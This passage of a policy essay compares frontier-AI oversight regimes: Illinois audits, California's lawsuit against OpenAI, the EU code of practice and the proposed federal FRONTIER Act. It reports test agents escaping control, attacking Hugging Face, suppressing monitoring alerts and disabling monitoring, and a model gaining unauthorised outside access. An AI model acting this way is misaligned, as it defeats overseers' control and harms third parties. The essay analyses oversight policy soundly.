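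Opponents were right that SB 1047 could have blocked some open models. Its supporters could fairly reply that a model shouldn't be published if anyone can modify it to give advice on weapons, and that the bill banned nothing less dangerous than that. The later laws avoid this dispute because none forbids a release. Developers of open models have to publish the same documents as other developers and, in Illinois, undergo the same audit. Jeremy Howard feared that licences would reserve powerful AI for a few big companies, but an Illinois auditor cannot block a model's release.

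### Finding enough auditors

SB 1047 would have required audits in 2026, when the organizations that specialize in evaluating frontier models had only a few hundred staff in total. Illinois's law gives them two more years and applies to so few companies that the shortage of evaluators may be manageable. METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 took one person's work for about half a year. If a full audit took ten times as much work and ten companies needed one, the audits would require about fifty people a year. That is a large but feasible share of the present workforce, and accounting firms with money to hire specialists may enter the market.

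It will be harder to tell good auditors from bad ones. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring people who understand the safety of frontier models. It also requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In accounting, where the phrase comes from, it refers to detailed published rules, but AI auditors have nothing comparable yet. The state does not license auditors, and the act sets no fine for careless work by an auditor. In 2025 the California Legislature considered a public register of AI auditors, which would at least have shown companies whom they could hire.

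SB 1047 had better answers to this problem. It would have had a state agency write the rules for audits and let the attorney general seek fines from auditors who recklessly broke them. Illinois left out the agency rules and the board. This avoided the complaint about bureaucracy that had followed SB 1047, but it left Illinois without a body that might stop companies from hiring the least demanding auditor. The federal draft of June 2026 would fill this gap by licensing auditors, and would have them judge whether a company's precautions are adequate.

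### California sues OpenAI

California has no audit law, so its attorney general, Rob Bonta, could not consult an auditor's report after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. His office announced an investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November he filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI's foundation and the company it oversees. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that demanded more openness from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

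The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment after removing protections that its public models have. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

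According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. If this is true, investigators used a subpoena to obtain, within weeks, information that the company had left out of its reports.

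OpenAI may not have had to report most of those incidents under SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws generally define a reportable incident by actual harm, such as death or injury, though some cases in which a model deceives its developer count without it. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, although the agents got into five customer datasets. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours whenever a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Some of the 80 incidents might have met that test.

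OpenAI denies that it deceived people. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a spokesman said that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other laboratories may well have the same problem, which would weaken the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless but would do little to answer the charge that its public assurances were false.

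Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer. The order to change matters more than the fine, since no auditor in Illinois will be able to order a company to change its practices.

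A lawsuit has other advantages over an audit. The state doesn't need the company's cooperation, and the state's lawyers aren't paid by the company and can question witnesses under oath. But a lawsuit would come too late with a more dangerous model, because Bonta could act only after agents had broken into someone else's computers, and a judge may take years to decide whether the precautions were adequate.

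An auditor might have done better, depending on when the audit took place. The framework that Illinois requires must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An auditor checking OpenAI's compliance in June 2026 could have asked how it isolated its test agents and who was monitoring them, but one who visited in January of the same annual cycle might have seen nothing wrong.

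The suit could also make companies less open. Boone reports that Bonta used OpenAI's publications against it, including its admission in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers' lawyers may now advise them to publish less about their failures. An auditor with a legal right to the files would still see those failures, but under the Illinois law the company could black out parts of the auditor's report before the attorney general read it.

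## The European Union's rules on independent evaluation

The European Union's regulator, unlike the attorney general of Illinois, gets an unredacted report on each of the most advanced models from companies that follow its code of practice. Since August 2026 it has also been able to demand the model itself. The code also requires outside tests before release, although a company can avoid them in two situations. No American law requires such tests.

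### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mostly regulates particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. It also has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must test such a model (including by attacking it), reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act does not expressly require outsiders to do any of this testing.

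These duties are too general for a company to know exactly what to do, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the writing of a more detailed code. Nearly 1,000 people took part, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), and the final version came out on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, and a company can show that it complies with the Act through the code or in some other way.

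The code's safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, turns the Act's duties into steps:

1. The company writes a safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; humans losing control of the model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
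3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, and goes ahead only if they are.
5. It reports its results and reasoning to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report first.
6. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

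As in Illinois, companies write their own criteria for what counts as acceptable, but in Europe they must justify those criteria to a regulator that can order stronger precautions.

### When an outsider must test the model

Before releasing a model, a signatory must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to its own. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, and good information security. The signatory must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

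The word "adequate" is open to interpretation, however. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the code for not specifying what appropriate access means in practice. A company could offer evaluators 20 days of access through a chat window and argue that this was enough for the risk in question.

The code defines an independent evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" and is free from the Signatory's control in reaching conclusions. This doesn't seem to rule out fees, but the code doesn't specify how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer before it counts as dependent. Like AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, the definition covers only ties to the developer being tested, so an evaluator partly owned by a competitor of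 that developer could qualify.

The AI Office has started to fill in these details. In July 2026 it presented a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts generally liked it but wanted clearer criteria for financial and management independence. A published score would make it harder for a company to defend hiring a weak evaluator, though the company would still choose the evaluator.

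The first exemption applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Suppose a company makes a cheaper version of a model, and the AI Office already has the original's full risk assessment. If the new version scores no higher on relevant tests and the company can foresee no materially different danger, the AI Office would probably learn little from another outside evaluation. But the company makes this judgment itself, and may disregard minor improvements that don't materially raise the risk. A model on the market before July 2025 can also serve as the safe comparison even if no outsider tested it, as long as there is no other reason to think it unsafe. Most new frontier models shouldn't qualify for the exemption, because they are much more capable than their predecessors. A company could more easily abuse the exemption through a series of small updates.

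A company is also exempt if it searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. The exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company might also find nobody because its terms were unattractive. The AI Office receives the company's justification for either exemption and can question it.

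After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless the model is similarly safe. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbour that Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, but they cover only evaluators the company has selected.

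### The drafts and the signatories

The drafters wanted some outside assessment from the first draft, in November 2024. The think tank interface urged them to require it by default and exempt only companies that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. The final text has almost the same rule, with a search period of 20 business days (four weeks), but adds the exemption for similar models.

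The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for the most advanced models, including one on independent assessors. When the draft appeared in March 2025, CCIA Europe, a technology trade association whose members include Google and Meta, objected to its outside risk assessments as burdensome. In the final code, the chapter on these models has ten commitments, and the rule on outside evaluators is in an appendix. The rule is less prominent there but just as binding, because the commitment on testing requires signatories to follow the appendix.

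In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly to protect young European companies such as France's Mistral AI. The Act made the duties binding but, as a partial concession, provided for a voluntary code for meeting them. Representatives of the member states endorsed the finished code in August 2025.

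Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Elon Musk's xAI called the copyright rules an overreach and signed only the safety chapter, which includes the measure on outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign any of the code, though it is still bound by the Act. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about outside evaluation, which the Act does not spell out. But the Act does require testing that reflects the state of the art, and it is reasonable to conclude that this includes testing by people who don't work for the developer.

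### What the AI Office can do

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have it restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A developer with sales of €20 billion could owe €600 million, roughly 200 times the largest fine in Illinois.

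The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives the Commission unusually broad power to demand access. It can ask for source code, weights and the computers that run the model, as well as any access that the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Otherwise, the developer might see the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

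The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It must consider whether they had contracts with the developer, or with any other developer, during at least the previous 12 months. This covers the recent employment and ties to competitors that Joe Bak-Coleman found missing from the AEF-1 checklist, although the Commission doesn't have to exclude experts who have such ties. A developer can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

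The Commission has few people to use these powers. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit, and they cited Britain's better-paid AI Security Institute as a model for recruiting. The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

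The European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models. By then, the office had also opened a whistleblower channel, which the chapter's lead authors had requested the year before.

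The AI Office soon faced a harder case, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

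As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings, which must come before any fine, could open that month.

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. It makes sense for a university experiment, but much less for a test that releases thousands of agents onto other people's computers. It would also be harder to invoke if a company was testing a version of a model it already sold in Europe. The code was also written on the assumption that signatories would manage risks throughout development. If the lawyers are right, however, the AI Office could inspect a model once it is on sale but could do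 little about an accident in the laboratory before then.

Safety groups want the AI Office to be bolder. In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, complained that the most demanding rules depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations independently, including claims about computing power and test results.

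### The competitiveness argument and the digital omnibus

While the EU was preparing to enforce these rules, it was also trying to regulate less. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on why Europe's economy was falling behind America's. He blamed much of the productivity gap on Europe's weakness in digital technology. He argued that overlapping regulations made this worse, because a small European company can't spread the cost of compliance over as many customers as a large American one. He warned that Europe might then depend on foreign AI it had little power to shape.

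In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped people harmed by AI to sue, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Its withdrawal removed a possible outside check, since plaintiffs' lawyers often find documents that a regulator never asked for. The withdrawal did not affect a separate directive on defective products, which covers software.

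The Commission proposed a larger retreat that November, in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. It delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit. These rules require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates:

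| Duties | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used in listed areas such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models, including the most advanced | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

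The omnibus therefore did not change the frontier rules, and it added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission defended the delays partly by saying that the technical standards companies needed were late. People worried about discrimination by today's AI lost more from the delays than people worried about catastrophe did. In 2025 Draghi had called for a pause in the high-risk rules, but he thought the code had helped clarify developers' responsibilities.

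Draghi's argument is much weaker against the frontier rules. The safety chapter's lead authors wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, most of which are American and can easily afford an evaluator. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. If the Commission doesn't raise the threshold or exempt less capable models, the rules could burden the smaller European developers that Draghi wanted to help. Europeans also lose out if companies delay releasing their best models in Europe.

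### How Europe compares with the United States

The EU has two systems of evaluation, and they answer the five questions about oversight very differently.

| | Evaluator under the code | Evaluation by the AI Office | Illinois audit from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The developer | The Commission | The developer |
| Who pays? | Not specified | The Commission | The developer |
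| What may the checker see? | Whatever is "adequate", sometimes including internals | Anything the evaluation needs, including weights | All materials reasonably necessary |
| May the checker publish? | Yes, within confidentiality terms | The Commission decides, and must protect trade secrets | The developer publishes a redacted report |
| What follows from a bad finding? | The developer must weigh it, and the AI Office can see it | Orders, a recall or a large fine | A possible fine if it shows a violation |

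An evaluator under the code is in much the same position as METR or an Illinois auditor, because the company still chooses the evaluator. However, the evaluator can test the model before release, and the regulator learns the result. The AI Office's own evaluation differs more, because the regulator chooses and pays the evaluator, as the researchers did in the Gujarat pollution trial. By contrast, America's CAISI can test a model only if the company agrees.

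The Commission has not yet announced a compulsory evaluation of a frontier model, so this advantage is still mainly theoretical. It may be cautious about ordering an American company to hand over its weights, because President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thinks discriminate against American technology. Meanwhile, the AI Office is exploring the gentler option of embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on the subject in January 2027, with topics including what the evaluators should see, when a company may redact their findings, and whether the AI Office should grade them.

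## Federal preemption and the FRONTIER Act

The United States has no federal law like the EU's rules for frontier models, so its laws for frontier developers come from states such as California, New York and Illinois. Since 2025 President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have repeatedly tried to block state AI laws, at first without offering federal rules in return. In 2026 two House members, one from each party, proposed that states give up some of their power over AI developers in exchange for a federal law requiring outside audits nationwide.

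### The moratorium and Trump's executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The moratorium was part of Trump's main tax and spending bill, which passed by a single vote. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, made it a condition of federal broadband money so that it would meet the rules for budget bills. A compromise to shorten it to five years failed, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they had clearly lost.

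Republicans were circulating similar language again that November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Congress didn't pass that either, and Trump acted alone, issuing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to set up a litigation task force with the "sole responsibility" of fighting states' AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving money from BEAD, a federal broadband programme, for anything other than building networks.

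Congress can override a state law by passing a statute, but a president cannot do so by executive order, which only directs federal officials. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law, which is difficult because Congress has passed no general AI law. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this objection to each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

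The order's clearest effect so far has been in Colorado, which passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as whom to hire. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, though Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law before Trump signed his order.

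In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. By the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

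The order has not stopped states from regulating frontier developers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and Illinois enacted its audit law seven months later. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against. Some legislators may have dropped bills for fear of a lawsuit or losing broadband money, but this would be hard for outsiders to detect.

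### Conflicting state laws

King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a single national framework is best where state laws would make companies file duplicate reports or, worse, meet contradictory requirements. Contradictory requirements might force a company to build separate products for different states or leave one of them.

State laws do impose some duplicate requirements. A developer that has a serious safety incident may have to report it to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours, but it can meet both deadlines by reporting to both states within 72 hours. The California, New York and Illinois laws also use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, so a company doesn't need a separate analysis of each law to find out whether it applies. State laws could contradict each other outright, as King fears, but these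 three don't seem to. The burden of complying with many state laws is also a more serious objection to laws like Colorado's original one, which applied to many ordinary businesses, than to laws for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

A better argument for national rules is that a company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so a state that regulates the training regulates it for the whole country. People in Texas can't vote out the Illinois legislators who decided how often OpenAI needs an audit. The federal government also has secret information about weapons that a state auditor or attorney general would normally lack. These are good reasons for Congress to write its own law, but not for it to block state laws without writing one.

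That was the main objection to the moratorium. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all became law after the July 2025 Senate vote, and the moratorium would have made them unenforceable until 2035. Companies would have had no legal duty in the United States to publish a safety framework or, from 2028, to hire an auditor. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

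Preemption is also the most valuable thing Congress can offer AI companies in exchange for accepting stricter rules. If Congress had granted it in 2025 without asking for anything in return, the companies would have had little reason to support a federal audit law later.

### Competition with China

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters in September 2026 that AI companies "can self-police". He opposed a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China". Trump called talk of danger from AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

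Johnson has a point about a pause that binds only American companies, since Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. His argument is much weaker against audits, because a company can keep developing and releasing models while an auditor examines it. Cost is unlikely to matter either, since even a thorough audit would cost a large developer only a tiny share of its revenue. Some audits might help the United States keep its lead, because finding that a company's model weights are easy to steal may prevent a Chinese rival from getting them. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also says the country can strengthen AI safety and still win the race (PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026)).

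Neither of the House proposals described below requires a company to wait for an auditor's approval before every release. The worry about China would be more serious if they did, because American developers might lose much of a few months' lead while waiting.

### What states would give up

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have barred every state from making or enforcing a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant everything a developer does before releasing a model, including deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The ban covered small models as well as frontier ones.

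The draft's federal duties and its preemption of state laws would both have expired after three years. Congress would then have had to renew them or leave regulation to the states again. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group as complaining that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". According to King, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption.

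The two sponsors cut the draft from nearly 300 pages to 74 and narrowed the preemption. Obernolte introduced the result, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with Trahan and four other members as co-sponsors. The six members are evenly split between the parties.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|
| What states could no longer regulate | The development of any AI model | Developers' disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, where these concern catastrophic risk |
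| State laws that already exist | Blocked if they specifically regulate development | Unclear |
| What states would keep | General laws, and rules on AI that is already released | General laws, rules on the use of AI, protections for children, and rules for the state's own purchases and use |
| When the preemption ends | After three years | Never, unless Congress changes the law |

It is unclear whether the bill would override existing state laws. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the listed areas. It does not define "new", though Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence. King takes the word to mean new state laws, which would leave California's SB 53 in force. A company's lawyers could argue that it means any duty beyond those in the federal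 bill. That argument would be particularly strong against the Illinois audit requirement, which companies don't have to meet until 2028.

The narrower preemption would still block a state from demanding a tougher audit than the federal one, even if the federal one turned out badly, or from making certification a condition of releasing a model. But the list does not seem to cover direct safety duties, such as the ability to shut a model down, which California's SB 1047 would have required of developers. California could still bring its lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face, because the suit relies on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. Any state attorney general who signed up would receive companies' reports and could sue to enforce the federal law.

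These changes won over some critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a safety group, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had described the draft as "net-negative", called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". King, who quotes both men, favours the bill and may have picked the friendliest reactions. In September Roll Call reported that the preemption still made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats.

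### Three sizes of developer

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by how much they earned and spent over the previous 36 months. Each group has all the duties of the groups above it in the table.

| Developer | Financial test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None, but it must have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours |
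| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

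The federal bill's yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, including the rules on choosing and paying the auditor. The auditor could interview staff and read unredacted documents, and the company would publish a redacted report. In Illinois, the attorney general gets only the redacted version. The federal bill is inconsistent about what officials would see. Two clauses would give the government a redacted audit report, while another would require the company to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

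An auditor of this kind can report only whether a company follows its own rules. King compares the job to quickly checking that a student's essay is complete and on topic, and the IVO's job to judging whether its arguments are sound. The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of review for the largest companies.

### How an IVO would assess a company

An IVO is a private organisation that the Commerce Department licenses to assess frontier developers. The idea is similar to the "regulatory market" in the 2020 report on checking developers' claims. King traces it to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, whose company would now be among those assessed. The process would work as follows:

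1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the licensing rules within 180 days.
2. An organisation that wants a licence submits its testing methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with the technology. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only if the organisation is independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan is adequate.
3. A very large developer chooses a licensed IVO and gives it access to records, staff and computer systems. The assessment covers models that the company uses only internally as well as those it sells.
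4. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. It lists weaknesses and recommends how to correct them.
5. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about them. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough, and the company must pass this opinion on to the government.
6. If the IVO learns something that overturns an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

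Because the report would go to the government and the company at the same time, the company couldn't get the IVO to soften a finding before officials saw it. The company would also have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days, and officials could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI both had more control over METR's reports in 2026 than the Act would give a company.

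A developer that has trained a frontier model and, over the past 36 months, has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI would be above the highest thresholds on both figures, so it would need a yearly auditor and an IVO. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August, and the company would have until 1 March 2028 to publish its framework and hire its auditor. The duty to hire an IVO starts a year after Commerce licenses the first one that can take on the work. If Commerce licensed that IVO on 1 December 2027, the company would have until 1 December 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029. That would be more than two years after the bill became law, which is a long time in frontier AI, though a much shorter deadline might force companies to hire inexperienced assessors.

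Suppose the IVO reports that the company's test agents could easily escape onto the internet, and the company replies that it intends to do nothing. The IVO would call this response inadequate, and the public and the government would find out. A company can owe $1 million a day for breaking its own framework, refusing access to an IVO or missing a report, but the bill contains no fine for leaving a weakness uncorrected. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on when companies must fix weaknesses, and the strength of the system may depend on those rules.

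A second developer also spent $12 billion but earned only $4 billion, which is below the revenue line. It would need the yearly auditor but no IVO, even if its model were as capable as the first company's. A third, which spent $12 billion on research and earned $40 million, would need neither. It would only have to publish a report on each new model and report incidents.

King considers this a loophole and wants the bill to cover any developer that passes either threshold. He is right, and the revenue tests in the state laws leave a similar gap. He also points out that the Under Secretary could raise the computing power threshold but never lower it. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, even the most advanced model might eventually fall outside the law. King suggests that the law should also cover any model that gets strong results on suitable tests.

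### Independence and loss of a licence

The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to be independent of the whole AI industry. This is stricter than the Illinois law and AEF-1, which deal only with ties to the company under review. IVOs would also have to disclose their sources of funding and audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The bill leaves the detailed rules to the Commerce Department, which would have to decide whether an organisation such as METR counts as independent when it accepts free use of AI companies' models and some of its staff have friends who work at those companies.

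The biggest threat to independence is that companies would choose their own IVOs. King expects competition to improve quality, because no developer wants an IVO that charges more or is known for being slow or incompetent. But a developer might also avoid an IVO known for finding problems, and competition for clients did not keep the pollution auditors in Gujarat honest.

The bill is meant to counter this pressure by putting the IVO's licence at risk. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified turn out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. In the June draft this rule had no exceptions, so an IVO could have lost its licence because a client ignored its advice. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO is exempt if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the company failed to carry it out. This is an improvement because it gives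 IVOs a reason to report problems in writing.

The threat works only if someone discovers the mistake. An accountant who approves false accounts may be exposed when the client runs out of money, but a company could have poor safeguards for years without a catastrophe. The government could find some mistakes earlier by ordering a second assessment to check an IVO's findings, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act permits second assessments but doesn't require them.

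IVOs would also be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An organisation with 50 employees could never pay for a billion dollars of damage, so few would take the job without protection. But the immunity means that a careless IVO would risk little worse than losing its licence.

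The Under Secretary would have a lot of influence over all of this and might not be very independent. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, and the bill sets no fixed term. In 2026, the Commerce Department fired a director of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, within days of hiring him. Trahan defends the choice of Commerce by arguing that it puts AI safety "out in the open" rather than burying it in the national security agencies, which handle much of the testing under Trump's order of June 2026.

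### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover training and internal use as well as sales. The Secretary would normally give the company a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but could skip this step if there was no time. The provisional order would last up to about 45 days. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to prove the case. A final order would then last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and someone who deliberately defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

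No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, so a mistaken order could keep a company's best model off the market for more than a month. This is a lot of power for one political appointee, but the government would struggle to respond to an imminent catastrophe if a company could first spend months in court. The bill also limits that power by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

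The bar for an order is high, since the bill sets the same minimum harm for a catastrophic risk as California's SB 53 does. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably wouldn't have met it. But OpenAI would have had to report the attack, because the bill counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. Many of the 80 incidents that California accuses OpenAI of hiding might have been serious incidents too. The Under Secretary could then have ordered a new assessment of the company.

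### How much risk is acceptable

An IVO has to decide whether a company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as precautions that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each, but it gives no method for the calculation.

Suppose a model will probably bring $50 billion in benefits and has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million when weighing a regulation's costs and benefits, so the 1,000 expected deaths would count as a loss of $13 billion and the model would pass. If the chance were one in 100, the loss would be $130 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so two honest IVOs could easily reach opposite conclusions.

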